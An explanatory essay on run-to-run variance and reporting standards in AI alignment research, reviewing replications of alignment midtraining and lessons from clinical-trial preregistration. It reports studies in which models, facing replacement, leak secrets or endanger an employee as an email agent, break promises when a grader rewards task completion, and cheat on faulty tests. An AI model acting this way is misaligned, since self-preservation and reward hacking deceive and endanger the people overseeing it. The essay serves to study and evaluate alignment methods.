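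Most comparisons of alignment methods can't come close to the bottom rows of this table. If a developer trains once with each of two equally good methods and the standard deviation is 2 points, the new method will lead by at least 4 points about 8% of the time. With the 4.4-point standard deviation from the Greek study, that rises to 26%. A developer who counts any lead as a win will report a win for the new method half the time when the two are equally good.

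Small experiments also exaggerate the gains they detect. With one run per method and a standard deviation of 2 points between runs, a lead has to reach about 5.5 points to be significant. If the true gain is 2 points, every significant result in favour of the new method will be at least 2.8 times the true gain. The measured gain will probably shrink when someone else repeats the experiment, even if both teams did everything right.

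### Many comparisons, and results that are not significant

Developers who make many comparisons, as Li did with 19 variants of DPO, need a stricter threshold. The simplest rule, the Bonferroni correction, divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. For 19 variants, that almost doubles the number of runs needed. With a standard deviation of 2 points, detecting a 4-point gap would take eight runs per method instead of four.

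Holm's method is less demanding. With 19 comparisons, it tests the strongest result against 5% divided by 19, the next against 5% divided by 18, and so on until one fails. *evalci* (2026), a software package for comparing language models, can apply this correction to every pair of models, not just the pairs a user might want to report.

Correcting for the number of comparisons isn't always necessary. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) tested whether one model could pass on its traits to another through apparently unrelated training data. It didn't correct for the number of traits because its claim was about whether this happened broadly, not about any single trait. A developer could reasonably make the same argument about a consistent improvement across many tests, but not about the few tests with the largest gains.

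Two methods may differ even if a comparison finds no significant difference. *A Measured Communication-Quality Frontier for Federated LoRA Fine-Tuning with Adaptive Phase-Switching* (2026) compares methods for training a model across many devices. With three seeds per method, two of the methods differed by 0.0043 in their loss on a small model. On a larger model the difference was not significant, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.0114 to 0.0114, so the gap could have been zero or as large as on the small model.

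To show that two methods are practically equal, a researcher has to decide in advance what difference would be too small to matter, then show that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that margin. This can take more runs than finding a difference. With a standard deviation of 2 points, showing that two equally good methods are within one point of each other would take about 69 runs each, whereas Li's comparison of loss functions had five.

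### When a run costs too much to repeat

Training a frontier model 63 times to confirm a one-point gain is impractical. Developers of the largest models therefore have a good reason not to repeat a run, though the result of a single run is still just as uncertain. That reason is much weaker for smaller models. A developer who tries dozens of settings during tuning usually has enough compute to train the chosen version and the baseline five times each with new seeds. Several other options take less compute, but each gives only part of the information that repeated training would.

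The approach that takes the least compute is to analyse a single trained model more thoroughly. In *SHARD*, Manoranjan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) developed a way of training models to answer sensitive questions more helpfully without becoming less safe. They compared methods prompt by prompt and found that nearly all the differences were highly significant. They lacked the resources to retrain with several seeds, so they sampled new answers from one trained model, which they acknowledge is no replacement for retraining. Their tests are good evidence that the particular models they trained differ, but weaker evidence that the method would work as well if the models were trained again.

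Developers can also repeat a part of the experiment that takes less compute, using resampled data. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI did this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (July 2026). They fine-tuned models on invented documents about what the models' grader wanted and what their users or developers wanted, then observed which preference the models followed. Each reported rate came from a single fine-tune, so to check how much the rates vary, they repeated one fine-tune five times on a 20-billion-parameter model, drawing a new sample of documents each time. The final rates all fell between 82% and 86%.

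This is less reassuring than it looks. Any two of the samples shared 81% to 84% of their documents, so Højmark and colleagues describe the spread as a lower bound. They had also used an earlier version of their recipe and tested only one setting. With 200 to 245 usable answers per run, chance differences in the answers alone could produce a range of almost six points, so the check detected no training variation distinguishable from noise in the test.

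Their largest effects are still far too big for this kind of variation to explain. A late version of OpenAI's o3 broke a promise in 87% of cases after training on documents saying that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and in 9% after training on documents saying that it rewarded honesty. But their conclusion that reinforcement learning increases this sensitivity is based on a single training run of o3. Repeating the fine-tuning can't show whether a second run of o3 would have developed the same way, and Højmark and colleagues list this as a limitation.

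Developers can also repeat the whole experiment on a small model and assume the large one varies by a similar amount, but this is risky. After fixing the software fault that affected the seeds, Li found that DPO's scores had a standard deviation of 0.61 points on the 1.5B model but 2.01 on a model of another size. The number of runs needed is proportional to the square of the standard deviation, so a developer who relied on the lower figure would plan only about an eleventh of them. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), which studied speech models, found that the required number of seeds more than doubled or halved between two amounts of training data, and concluded that researchers have to estimate it separately for each setting.

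For a large model, the best compromise may be to repeat only the control (the baseline run). Kirouane and Petrocheilos report that one additional training run was enough to overturn five conclusions they had already written down. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) had confidence intervals that covered only the choice of test problems, so it added the variation between its two control runs and then did not rely on differences smaller than about three points.

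A second run is more useful for revealing large variation between runs than for ruling it out. Two runs will differ by less than half a standard deviation about 28% of the time, and training will then look much more stable than it is. If Kirouane and Petrocheilos had trained only the models that scored 76.2 and 76.4, they would have had no reason to suspect that a third could score 68.7.

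## What happened when others tested alignment midtraining

Alignment midtraining is one of the few methods that other teams tested soon after its developers reported success. A non-profit group in Cambridge, England, published the first large experiment at the start of 2026. OpenAI then tried the same documents on a bigger model, researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme developed a different version, and a fourth team looked for cases where the method fails.

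### Documents about well-behaved AIs

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, asked whether language models misbehave partly because their training data contains so much text about AIs misbehaving. They compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. One was trained on ordinary data, and another on data with most text about AI removed. For the other two, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and behaves well (for one model) or badly (for the other).

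Their test had 4,174 questions, each offering one aligned and one misaligned action. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from articles, podcasts and a textbook on AI safety. The developers generated about 2,800 synthetic documents of each kind for every question based on articles and podcasts, but none for the textbook questions.

| Training data | Misaligned answers, questions with matching documents (%) | Misaligned answers, textbook questions (%) |
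|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45 | 40 |
| Most text about AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| Documents about misbehaving AIs added | 51 | 40 |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9 | 6 |

The result on the textbook questions shows that the model had not simply memorised the right answers. But those questions came from the same writer, used the same two-option format, and covered similar risks. A commenter on the December 2025 post that announced *Alignment Pretraining* guessed that much of the effect came from how closely the documents resembled the questions. One of the developers' own experiments fits that guess. Training on 880 million tokens of classic fiction rewritten to include a kindly AI worked far less well than training on documents based on the test.

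The models then went through SFT and DPO. With a system prompt asking for helpful, harmless and honest behaviour, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, and the model trained on good examples did so 9% of the time. Developers may also be able to add the documents to an existing model without repeating all of pretraining. When Tice and colleagues added them during only the last 1% of pretraining, the model gave misaligned answers 15.2% of the time after post-training, compared with 13.2% when the documents were included throughout.

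Each full run took about 20,000 H100 GPU-hours, so the developers trained each model once. Their error bars cover variation across eight ways of presenting the questions, but not variation between training runs. Still, a 36-point drop is much larger than a change of seed usually produces, and separate runs that added the documents at different stages showed effects in the same direction.

The size of the effect changed between the two public versions of the work. After post-training with the helpful-and-harmless prompt, the model trained on good examples gave 24% misaligned answers in the December version and 9% in the February version. By February the developers had expanded their dataset from about 560,000 documents to 15 million. They had also fixed a flaw in the comparison. The December model was trained on both the added documents and the filtered data, so nobody could tell how much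 each contributed, and commenters had asked for a version with the documents alone.

### OpenAI tries the same documents

In March 2026, OpenAI published a midtraining experiment that used the documents Tice and colleagues had released. OpenAI trained one copy of its model on about 340 million tokens of documents about well-behaved AIs, another on the same amount about misbehaving AIs, and a third on neither. All three copies then had the same reasoning training, including reinforcement learning on maths and code. OpenAI left out safety training because it could have hidden or exaggerated the effect of the documents.

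The effect faded as the tests became less like the documents.

| Type of test | Result |
|---|---|
| The original multiple-choice questions | Good examples did best and bad examples worst, with smaller gaps than in the original study |
| Seven chat tests, including blackmail and deception | Either kind of document did at least as well as none, with no consistent difference between the two kinds |
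| Agentic tests, in which the model carries out a task and may scheme or cheat | No significant difference on average |

The chat results fit the original theory least well. On a benchmark of concern for human well-being, the model that had read about misbehaving AIs scored highest. OpenAI suggests that both kinds of document may make alignment failures more salient to a model, which then learns good behaviour more efficiently in later training. If so, the documents help, but not because the model imitates the AIs it has read about. Tice and colleagues had already seen a hint of this in their February results, where, after post-training, the model trained on bad examples also gave fewer misaligned answers than the ordinary model.

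One of the original developers replied publicly and took a more favourable view. The developer said that the effect on the multiple-choice questions had survived heavy reinforcement learning, that capabilities had not suffered, and that the model trained on good examples had done better on some of the scheming tests. The developer conceded that agentic behaviour had not improved broadly and that most of the benefit seemed to come from making the concepts salient, but added that the team had built the dataset in about three days to answer a narrow question, and that better documents could do much more.

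That last point is reasonable, but it is a prediction. The paper also went beyond a narrow question by recommending that AI developers consider pretraining for alignment as well as for capabilities. By June, Geodesic Research, which produced the original study, was more cautious, describing alignment pretraining as "not a one-size-fits-all solution" once a model goes through a company's full post-training.

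### How much the null result shows

A finding of no effect needs as much scrutiny as a finding of improvement. OpenAI trained one model per condition. By the usual power calculation, such a comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a true gap only if the gap is about four times the standard deviation between training runs. The gap would have to be about 8 points if the standard deviation is 2 points, and about 17 if it is 4.4, as in the Greek study. Averaging over several agentic tests doesn't help much, because a lucky or unlucky training run can affect all of them. OpenAI's result is good evidence against an improvement as large as the original one, but OpenAI could easily have missed an improvement of five points.

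OpenAI also changed several things at once. Its model was larger, its later training was different, and it trained on the documents without mixing in ordinary text. It seems to have used the December dataset, because it gives the original result as about 75% aligned answers, which matches the December figure and not the February one. The main model in the February version was trained on 5.5 billion tokens of synthetic documents, 16 times as many as OpenAI used. But the smaller amount of data is a weak explanation for OpenAI's result, because Tice and colleagues got most of their effect from 500 million tokens added at the end.

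In OpenAI's tests, the same three models differed on the original questions but not on the agentic tests, so model size and the amount of data can't by themselves explain why the effect faded. Either the behaviour did not carry over to agentic tasks, or the agentic tests were too noisy to show it.

OpenAI had some interest in the outcome, because a finding that midtraining adds little would favour deliberative alignment, an approach it had already developed for a later stage of training. But it also had a reason to hope midtraining worked, because the documents were public and it could have used them itself. A drug company has no such reason to hope that a rival's patented drug succeeds. Tomek Korbak, the first author of OpenAI's test, had also published work in 2023 on building human preferences into pretraining, so any allegiance probably favoured midtraining. Kyle O'Brien, one of the original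 developers, commented on a draft. These facts make a biased test less likely, but the test still relied on single runs.

### Documents that explain a specification

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different problem, which is that examples of good behaviour rarely show the principle behind them, so a model may learn the wrong one. The developers, two Anthropic fellows and three Anthropic researchers, first train a model on documents that discuss its specification and the reasons for it, then fine-tune it on examples.

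To illustrate the idea, they trained two small Llama models on documents explaining a preference for cream cheese over Brie. One model's documents attributed the preference to a love of affordable things, and the other's to a love of American things. They then fine-tuned both models identically on cheese preferences. Afterward, the first model preferred affordable things in other areas, such as art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on political questions.

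The more serious experiment placed the model in a scenario where it works as a company's email agent, learns that it may be replaced, and can leak secrets or endanger an employee to prevent this. Li and colleagues wrote a specification about self-preservation and trained two Qwen models on documents about it, then on single-turn conversations that demonstrated its principles. Misconduct fell from 68% to 5% on Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% on Qwen3-32B. Training on the conversations alone, with written-out reasoning included, left the rates at 48% and 14%, respectively.

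These averages come from four training seeds, which makes them more reliable than either OpenAI's result or the original one. The test also looks quite different from the training conversations, since it involves tools, long documents and a temptation that the model has to discover for itself. Its subject is closer to the training, because the specification deals with fear of replacement and the test measures what a model does when it faces replacement.

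Li and colleagues then varied the number of fine-tuning examples from 1,250 to 80,000, this time with one seed. Midtraining helped at every size. On Qwen2.5, fine-tuning alone needed about 40 times as much data to do as well. But on Qwen3, fine-tuning with reasoning caught up at the largest sizes, and both methods came close to zero misconduct, so midtraining may only reduce the amount of data that model needs. The developers say a harder test is needed to find out, and midtraining might not add much when reasoning training uses a lot of compute.

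### Half of a rival's method as the baseline

Li and colleagues describe their results as "substantially outperforming the deliberative alignment baseline". But their baseline, which they describe as "based on the SFT stage", leaves out the reinforcement learning that forms the second stage of OpenAI's method.

The comparison is a fair test of whether documents add something to fine-tuning, because neither group of models had the reinforcement learning. It provides very little evidence about whether midtraining beats deliberative alignment as OpenAI uses it, because the reported win was over a version without that stage.

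Reinforcement learning is expensive and harder to set up, which could explain why the second stage was left out. But on Qwen3 the baseline was only seven points behind, and more fine-tuning data closed the gap, so the missing stage might have closed it too. Li and colleagues also write that neither documents nor fine-tuning alone "comes close" to the combination, which describes the 43-point gap on Qwen2.5 much better than the seven-point gap on Qwen3.

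### An attempt to break the method

*Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, September 2026) is the most critical study so far. Most of it uses newly invented tasks rather than replicating earlier work. The researchers could control exactly what a model had read and what it had seen demonstrated in these tasks. They used models of up to 110 billion parameters and up to a billion tokens of documents.

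In the main task, the model assigns crews to trading ships in a fictional world. It can follow a charter that shares work fairly, or choose the cheapest crew. Some models first read documents about dispatchers who follow the charter, while a control group read unrelated text. All were then fine-tuned on 8,192 examples. In one version of the fine-tuning, the crew the charter called for was always also the cheapest. In another, 164 of the examples (2%) favoured the cheapest crew when the charter called for a different one.

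| Documents read by the 110B model | Followed the charter after ambiguous examples (%) | Followed it when 2% of examples favoured profit (%) |
|---|---|---|
| About the charter | 90 | 13 |
| Unrelated | 37 | 5 |
| Advantage from midtraining | 53 | 8 |

So 164 examples removed most of the effect of 190 million tokens of documents. More of the documents' effect survived in the reverse experiment. A model trained on documents about profit-seeking dispatchers still chose profit in 46% of cases when 2% of its later examples favoured the charter, compared with 9% for the control.

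The model that had stopped following the charter could still recite it, and its responses expressed a preference for rules over profit about as often as those of the model that had kept following the charter. A developer who tested the first model only by talking to it would have concluded that the training had worked.

Baines and colleagues also tested whether models would follow rules that appeared in the documents but not in the fine-tuning examples. Midtraining raised how often the largest model did so from 19% to 53%, and a smaller model from 26% to 37%. Much of midtraining's success seems to come from worked examples in the documents. With ambiguous fine-tuning, a 12-billion-parameter model followed the charter 65% of the time after training on the usual documents, 37% after training on documents without worked examples, and 22% after training on unrelated text. If midtraining depends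 on demonstrations, it will be less useful for behaviour that nobody can demonstrate, which is where developers would most like it to help.

These results need the same caution as the developers' own, since people who set out to stress-test a method have a reason to emphasise its failures. Most of the results come from a single training run, and two artificial tasks can't represent alignment in general. The wording is also sometimes stronger than the data. In the second task, the models learned an imaginary version of the programming language Python. According to that experiment's heading, midtraining followed by fine-tuning "does not generalize to held-out rules". Yet after training on 200 million tokens of documents and then fine-tuning on about a thousand examples of other rules, the largest model still followed the rules left out of those examples in 50% of cases, while the control never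 did. The rate had been 75% before the fine-tuning, though, and smaller models did much worse.

### Rerunning the Anthropic experiments

In an appendix to the stress test, Baines and colleagues reran two of the experiments by Li and colleagues, and the two reruns had very different outcomes. They reproduced the email-agent result, finding nearly the same rates of misconduct when they tested the models that Li and colleagues had released.

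| Model | Reported misconduct, Qwen2.5 / Qwen3 (%) | Misconduct when retested, Qwen2.5 / Qwen3 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No added training | 68 / 54 | 67 / 51 |
| Fine-tuning with reasoning | 48 / 14 | 48 / 14 |
| Documents, then fine-tuning with reasoning | 5 / 7 | 3 / 11 |

They also trained new models, which is a stronger check. On Qwen2.5, misconduct was 6% with documents and 44% with fine-tuning alone. A second team has produced this large effect with its own training runs, so it is one of the better-supported results in this area. On Qwen3, misconduct was 11% with documents, and the lead over fine-tuning alone shrank from seven points to about three, which could be chance.

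Baines and colleagues dispute a further claim, that midtraining protects a model against bad examples in the fine-tuning data. When they replaced 2% of the good examples with ones that violated the specification, misconduct on the midtrained Qwen2.5 model rose from 6% to 31%. With 20% bad examples it reached 67%, the same as with no alignment training. A chart in the original paper shows a much flatter curve, but that curve starts at about 50% misconduct with no bad examples, which leaves it little room to rise. The same paper reports 5% for what should be the same condition. Baines and colleagues reproduced the 5% and not the 50%, so the chart is probably wrong or describes a different setup. A search found no published reply from Li and colleagues.

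Even so, midtraining kept most of its advantage here. With 2% bad examples, the model without midtraining misbehaved 65% of the time, and midtraining lowered that rate by 34 points, compared with 38 when there were no bad examples. In the shipping task, the same share of conflicting examples had cut the advantage from 53 points to eight. The midtrained model's behaviour can fairly be called "not robust" in both tasks, but midtraining lost most of its benefit only in the shipping task.

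The cheese experiment held up less well. Baines and colleagues repeated it on six small models and asked whether the documents changed the effect of the fine-tuning, or simply pushed the model's opinions in one direction. Let $T$ be how strongly a model shows a value such as liking affordable things, with the first subscript showing whether it read the documents (1 or 0) and the second whether it had the cheese fine-tuning. They calculated

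$$I = (T_{11} - T_{01}) - (T_{10} - T_{00})$$

Suppose the documents raise $T$ by 20 points in models that had the cheese fine-tuning and by 10 points in models that did not. Then $I$ is 10 points, which means the documents increased the fine-tuning's effect on $T$. If they raise $T$ equally in both groups, $I$ is zero, and the documents raised $T$ without changing the fine-tuning's effect.

Tests of six models on two values gave 12 results, of which six were clearly positive, one was marginal and five were not significant. Baines and colleagues call the effects "small and inconsistent", and the average was only about six points. On Llama, the family Li and colleagues had used, the effect was 16 points for pro-American views and slightly below zero for affordability. But no result was significantly negative, and chance alone should produce only about 0.3 significant positive results out of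 12. An effect probably exists, although each result comes from one training run and the error bars leave out variation between runs.

This was also not an exact repeat, because some of the data and scoring code was unavailable and the testers always took the model's most likely answer instead of sampling. For the experiment with bad examples, they had to write the training code and the examples themselves. The weak cheese results show that the effect does not appear in every small model when someone follows the published description. They don't show that the original results were wrong, since any of these differences might matter.

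### Rivals and collaborators as testers

A competitor that wants to use a method has good reason to find out whether it works. In June 2026 the interpretability team at Google DeepMind described adapting Li and colleagues' approach to Gemini 3 Flash. Fine-tuning on synthetic conversations improved results on all four of the team's safety tests. Midtraining improved results on most of them and often added to the benefit of fine-tuning.

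The team worked for many weeks before getting a positive result, and midtraining often badly damaged the model's abilities. Several changes seemed to help, including planning and rewriting the documents more carefully and starting from a model that had not yet had post-training. The team did not test most of these changes separately.

This makes OpenAI's null result less surprising, because a first attempt can fail for reasons that have little to do with the idea. It also makes Google DeepMind's success less independent than it looks. A team that keeps changing the recipe until the scores improve has the same advantage as a developer who tries many settings, and Google DeepMind's team guided its work with its automated audit, which was one of the four tests.

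The testers had ties to the developers. David Africa co-wrote both the original study and the stress test. Korbak, who led OpenAI's test, now advises Geodesic Research, as do researchers from Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Coefficient Giving funds both Geodesic and the stress test. These ties are a weakness by the standards of a neutral comparison, but they did not stop anyone from publishing unwelcome results. They may even have helped, since a tester who knows the developers can ask them how they did something.

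Some of the same people have since published unfavourable results about a method of their own. Korbak and several of the original developers co-wrote *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (O'Brien, Young and colleagues, 2026). They used midtraining to teach a model that bad behaviour belongs only in a specially marked context, then fine-tuned it on risky advice inside that context. On a 120-billion-parameter model, this reduced risky advice outside the context from 49% to 21%. But the effect did not reliably carry over to models of 30 and 550 billion parameters, and it worked better to simply tell the model during fine-tuning that it is an assistant that gives harmful advice. O'Brien and colleagues reported both failures in the paper's summary. Developers have less to gain from overselling a method when they expect colleagues at other labs to try it.

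A less obvious problem is that Li and colleagues, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all used scenarios from the same 2025 study of AI agents facing replacement. If those scenarios predict real misconduct poorly, the teams could all reach the same wrong conclusion.

### What could explain the disagreements

The first disagreement is that Tice and colleagues found a large effect, while OpenAI found none in its agentic tests. Scale is unlikely to explain this. In the shipping task, midtraining had no effect on a 4-billion-parameter model and a clear effect on three larger ones, so a bigger model should if anything respond more. The choice of measure explains more, because OpenAI did find the effect when it used the original questions. The remaining disagreement is over how far the result extends beyond those questions, and Tice and colleagues had acknowledged that their models were too weak for agentic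 tests.

Later training probably also contributed. Tice and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning and DPO, while OpenAI used extensive reinforcement learning. When Baines and colleagues replaced supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning in the shipping task, without letting the model reason first, the advantage from midtraining fell to eight points. But Kutasov and colleagues found that the gains from their constitutional documents lasted through reinforcement learning, so the outcome may depend on the documents or on what the later training rewards.

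Li and colleagues succeeded on an agentic test where OpenAI saw no overall benefit, and the training data is a strong candidate for explaining the difference. OpenAI's documents described AIs making choices, while Li and colleagues' documents explained the principles behind a specification, and their fine-tuning then demonstrated the same principles. OpenAI's models had no such demonstrations because OpenAI had deliberately left out safety training. Later training also differed between the two studies, since Li and colleagues did not put their models through reasoning training afterwards.

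The stage at which a model is trained on the documents could matter too. For the email-agent test, Li and colleagues trained models that had already been through post-training. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, found that this can damage a model. After training of this kind on documents about an unrelated subject, a Qwen3 model assigned a 53% probability to the fictional Tyrell Corporation being real, up from 3%. When Nutter and colleagues instead trained the base model on the documents and transferred the change in its weights to the finished assistant, the figure was 18%. Such damage can distort a safety score. Google DeepMind's team sometimes struggled to distinguish a model that refused to misuse a tool from one that had lost the ability to use it.

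Chance could explain much of the disagreement over the cheese results, since the testers had one run per condition and the effects were small, but it is not a plausible reason for the difference between 5% and 50% misconduct in the original paper on model specifications. Only Li and colleagues can explain that difference, by releasing the data behind the chart.

Separating the effect of the data from that of later training would take a new experiment. Models trained on each set of documents would go through the same post-training, with and without reinforcement learning, several times each. Geodesic Research announced a partial version in June. It plans to reproduce the midtraining and fine-tuning on large open models, then apply the kind of agentic reinforcement learning that companies use.

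## What advance registration and reporting rules would change

Readers of the midtraining studies usually couldn't tell which tests, baselines and numbers of runs the developers had planned and which they chose after seeing some results. Medicine has had the same problem for decades, and its main remedy is to have researchers publicly register their plans before they know the results.

### How medicine made registration compulsory

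The US government opened a public registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000. In September 2004 the 11 member journals of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors announced that they would consider a trial of a treatment's efficacy only if its sponsor had registered it (BioCentury, *Journals to require trial registration*, 2004). The rule took effect in July 2005.

The current ICMJE rule, *L. Clinical Trials*, requires a trial to be registered by the time the first patient consents to take part. The entry has 24 fields and is inadequate if any one of them is uninformative. The editors say that registering a trial after it has finished serves none of the purposes of registration, which include preventing selective publication.

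US law has added to the pressure from journals. Under a 2007 act, whoever is responsible for certain drug and device trials must register them and post a summary of the results, normally within a year of the trial's main completion date. According to Califf, Cutler and colleagues (2025), in *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results*, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enforces this by sending a preliminary notice, then a formal one if the problem continues. The latest letters went out in October, according to Russo (2026), in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs*. But Califf and colleagues, who mostly worked at the FDA, estimate that the law covers fewer than 15% of recent registered studies.

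Reporting has improved a great deal where the law applies. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* covers trials of psychiatric and neurological drugs. Sponsors had posted results for 10% of the 101 trials that predated the law's requirements and for all 41 of the later ones. Among trials without a positive result, 17 of the 29 earlier ones were missing from journals or published with a misleading interpretation, compared with one of the six later ones. With only six later trials, chance would produce an improvement at least this large about 8% of the time.

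### Fewer successes in heart trials

Registration may also change trial results. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of heart drugs and supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with only two of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. Investigators had registered all the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

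The best evidence that registration contributed is that 12 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other measure related to heart disease. If investigators had been free to choose the primary outcome after seeing the results, about half of the 25 trials could have claimed success, which is close to the earlier rate.

Kaplan and Irvin considered other explanations. Tougher comparators can't explain the fall, because the share of trials using a placebo hardly changed. Company influence should have pushed results the other way, and 23 of the 25 later trials had some industry support. They found it harder to rule out improvements in ordinary heart care, which leave a new treatment less room to help. The NHLBI also became much more involved in running the trials.

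Later trials may also have shown fewer benefits because they measured outcomes that were harder to improve. By a rough count from the paper's tables, 16 of the earlier trials had an indirect primary outcome, such as blood pressure or artery width, compared with four of the later ones. But even among trials that measured deaths or events such as heart attacks, the share showing a benefit fell from seven of 14 earlier trials to one of 21 later ones.

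The timing is a bigger problem for the theory that registration caused the fall. Eighteen of the 25 later trials received their first funding before the registry opened, so their investigators can't have registered them at the start, though they may still have fixed the primary outcome before anyone analysed the data. Kaplan and Irvin make no causal claim, since many other things changed around 2000. Oostrom found that the sponsorship effect shrank after journals began to require registration, which also suggests that registration had an effect, but other changes during that period could explain this result too.

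### Outcomes that change after registration

Registration lets other people discover when researchers have changed their outcomes, though it can't prevent the change. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) compared every trial published in five leading medical journals over six weeks in late 2015 with its protocol or registry entry. They found undeclared discrepancies in 58 of 67 trials. The papers correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also included 365 new outcomes without declaring them as new, more than five per trial.

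The figure of 58 overstates the problem, because a trial counted even if it left out only one secondary outcome. Thirteen trials left out a primary outcome altogether. Goldacre and colleagues didn't measure whether the changes favoured the treatment, but they cite a 2015 review in which eight studies had examined this and found that switching favoured significant results in half the trials.

They then wrote to the journals about all 58 trials. The journals published 23 of the letters, and two of the five rejected every letter they received. All five had endorsed CONSORT, the reporting checklist for trials, which allows changes to outcomes if the authors declare them.

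Rules that require clinical trial results to be posted have created a second record to compare with the published paper. Talebi, Redberg and Ross (2020), in *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications*, found at least one discrepancy between the two records in 74% of large, late-stage trials published in high-impact journals.

### Checklists work when someone checks

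The largest review of CONSORT's effects, *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting* (Turner, Shamseer and colleagues, 2012), drew on 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials. Journals that endorsed the checklist had more complete reporting on 25 of 27 measures, although only five of the differences were statistically significant.

Three of the five authors had led the development of CONSORT and a fourth worked for it, so this was a developer's evaluation of its own method. None of the evaluations was randomised, so the results may only reflect that good journals are more likely both to endorse checklists and to publish complete reports.

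Two later experiments were randomised. In *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness*, Speich, Mann and colleagues (2023) emailed some reviewers of trial reports a list of ten important checklist items. Published papers whose reviewers were sent the list adequately reported 69.3% of the items, compared with 66.6% for the other papers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A parallel experiment with trial protocols found almost no difference.

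Blanco, Schroter and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting*, had an expert check eight items in each manuscript and tell the authors what was missing. Authors who received this report covered an average of 7.0 of the eight items, compared with 5.7 for the rest. The check took about 87 minutes per paper. The experiment had only 24 manuscripts, and the researchers had to estimate final scores for the six that the journal rejected, but the result makes sense because it is harder for an author to ignore an editor's list of specific omissions than for a reviewer to ignore a general reminder.

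The 2025 revision of CONSORT added seven items and a section on open science. Hopewell and colleagues now want authors to say where readers can find the statistical analysis plan, the data and the code.

### Review before the results exist

In a registered report, a journal reviews the study plan and agrees to publish the study before anyone knows the outcome. The researchers then don't need a positive result to get published, and the reviewers can still improve the design.

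*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared registered reports with ordinary psychology papers. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of 152 ordinary papers but in only 44% of 71 registered reports. More than half of the registered reports were replications, and people often replicate findings they doubt. Even among the registered reports that were original studies, only half had a positive result. Some researchers may have chosen the format because they were testing a riskier idea, so bias in ordinary papers probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

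The 96% is very close to the share of fluid-simulation papers that reported a win for machine learning, 76 of 82.

### What machine learning has tried

Machine learning researchers have tried a similar format. Workshops at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, invited proposals without results in 2020 and 2021. Reviewers judged the proposals, and researchers whose proposals were accepted then ran the experiments. Participation was voluntary, so the workshops showed that the format is workable but not how it would affect developers who have a favorable result to protect.

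Checklists have spread much further. In 2019 NeurIPS introduced one that covers the range of hyperparameters searched, the number of runs and the meaning of error bars. Pineau and colleagues (2021) reported in *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* that the share of accepted papers with code rose from under half to about three quarters that year. The conference had also begun to encourage authors to submit code, so the checklist may not have caused the increase.

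Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023), in *Reproducibility in NLP*, analysed 10,405 responses to a similar checklist for language research. Reporting of hyperparameters improved after the checklist was introduced, but only 46% of authors said they would release their code. The responses are self-reported, and an author who tuned only the new method can still truthfully answer yes to every question about hyperparameters.

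Documentation is worse for evaluations of finished models, as Reuel and colleagues found.

A study of AI agents shows that much stricter practice is possible. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents worked on programming problems that included a faulty test, which they could pass only by cheating. Before each experiment, Vaid wrote a protocol that fixed the design, sample size, primary outcome, comparisons and analysis code, and gave a predicted range for each result. Vaid dated and explained any later changes, and labelled the pooled analysis of all the experiments as planned afterwards.

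The paper includes results that a selective author might have left out. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread widely on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rules on the second. Vaid also acknowledges that a comparison between two kinds of network had little power to detect a difference.

However, Vaid kept the protocols in the project's repository and plans to release them when a journal publishes the article. Readers can't check them until then, and their dates come from Vaid's records instead of an outside registry. The experiments also used existing models and needed no training, so repeating a condition 84 times took far fewer resources than it would in a comparison of training methods.

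### A registration form for two training methods

The Open Science Framework, a general research site, would be a suitable place for a developer to register a comparison of alignment methods. Speich and colleagues used it for their two experiments because ClinicalTrials.gov initially refused them for not measuring anyone's health.

The entry below is for an invented comparison between DPO and a new method on an open model with 8 billion parameters.

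| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The new method makes this model deceive users less often than DPO does |
| Models | One named version of the model, after the same SFT |
| Data | The same 60,000 preference pairs for both methods, with a digital fingerprint of the file |
| Baseline and who tunes it | DPO, tuned by its original authors or, if they decline, by a named outside team |
| Tuning budget | 20 settings per method, one run each, scored on questions that are not in the final test |
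| Primary measure | Percentage of 1,000 new conversations in which the model deceives the user, by majority vote of LLM judges from three companies |
| Smallest difference that matters | 3 percentage points |
| Seeds | Ten new seeds for each method's chosen setting |
| Stopping rule | Stop after 20 completed runs, with no scoring before then; replace only runs that crash, and list them |
| Analysis | Difference between the two averages, with a 95% confidence interval based on variation between runs; code attached |
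| Commitment to publish | All 60 results within a year, including the tuning runs, whatever they show |

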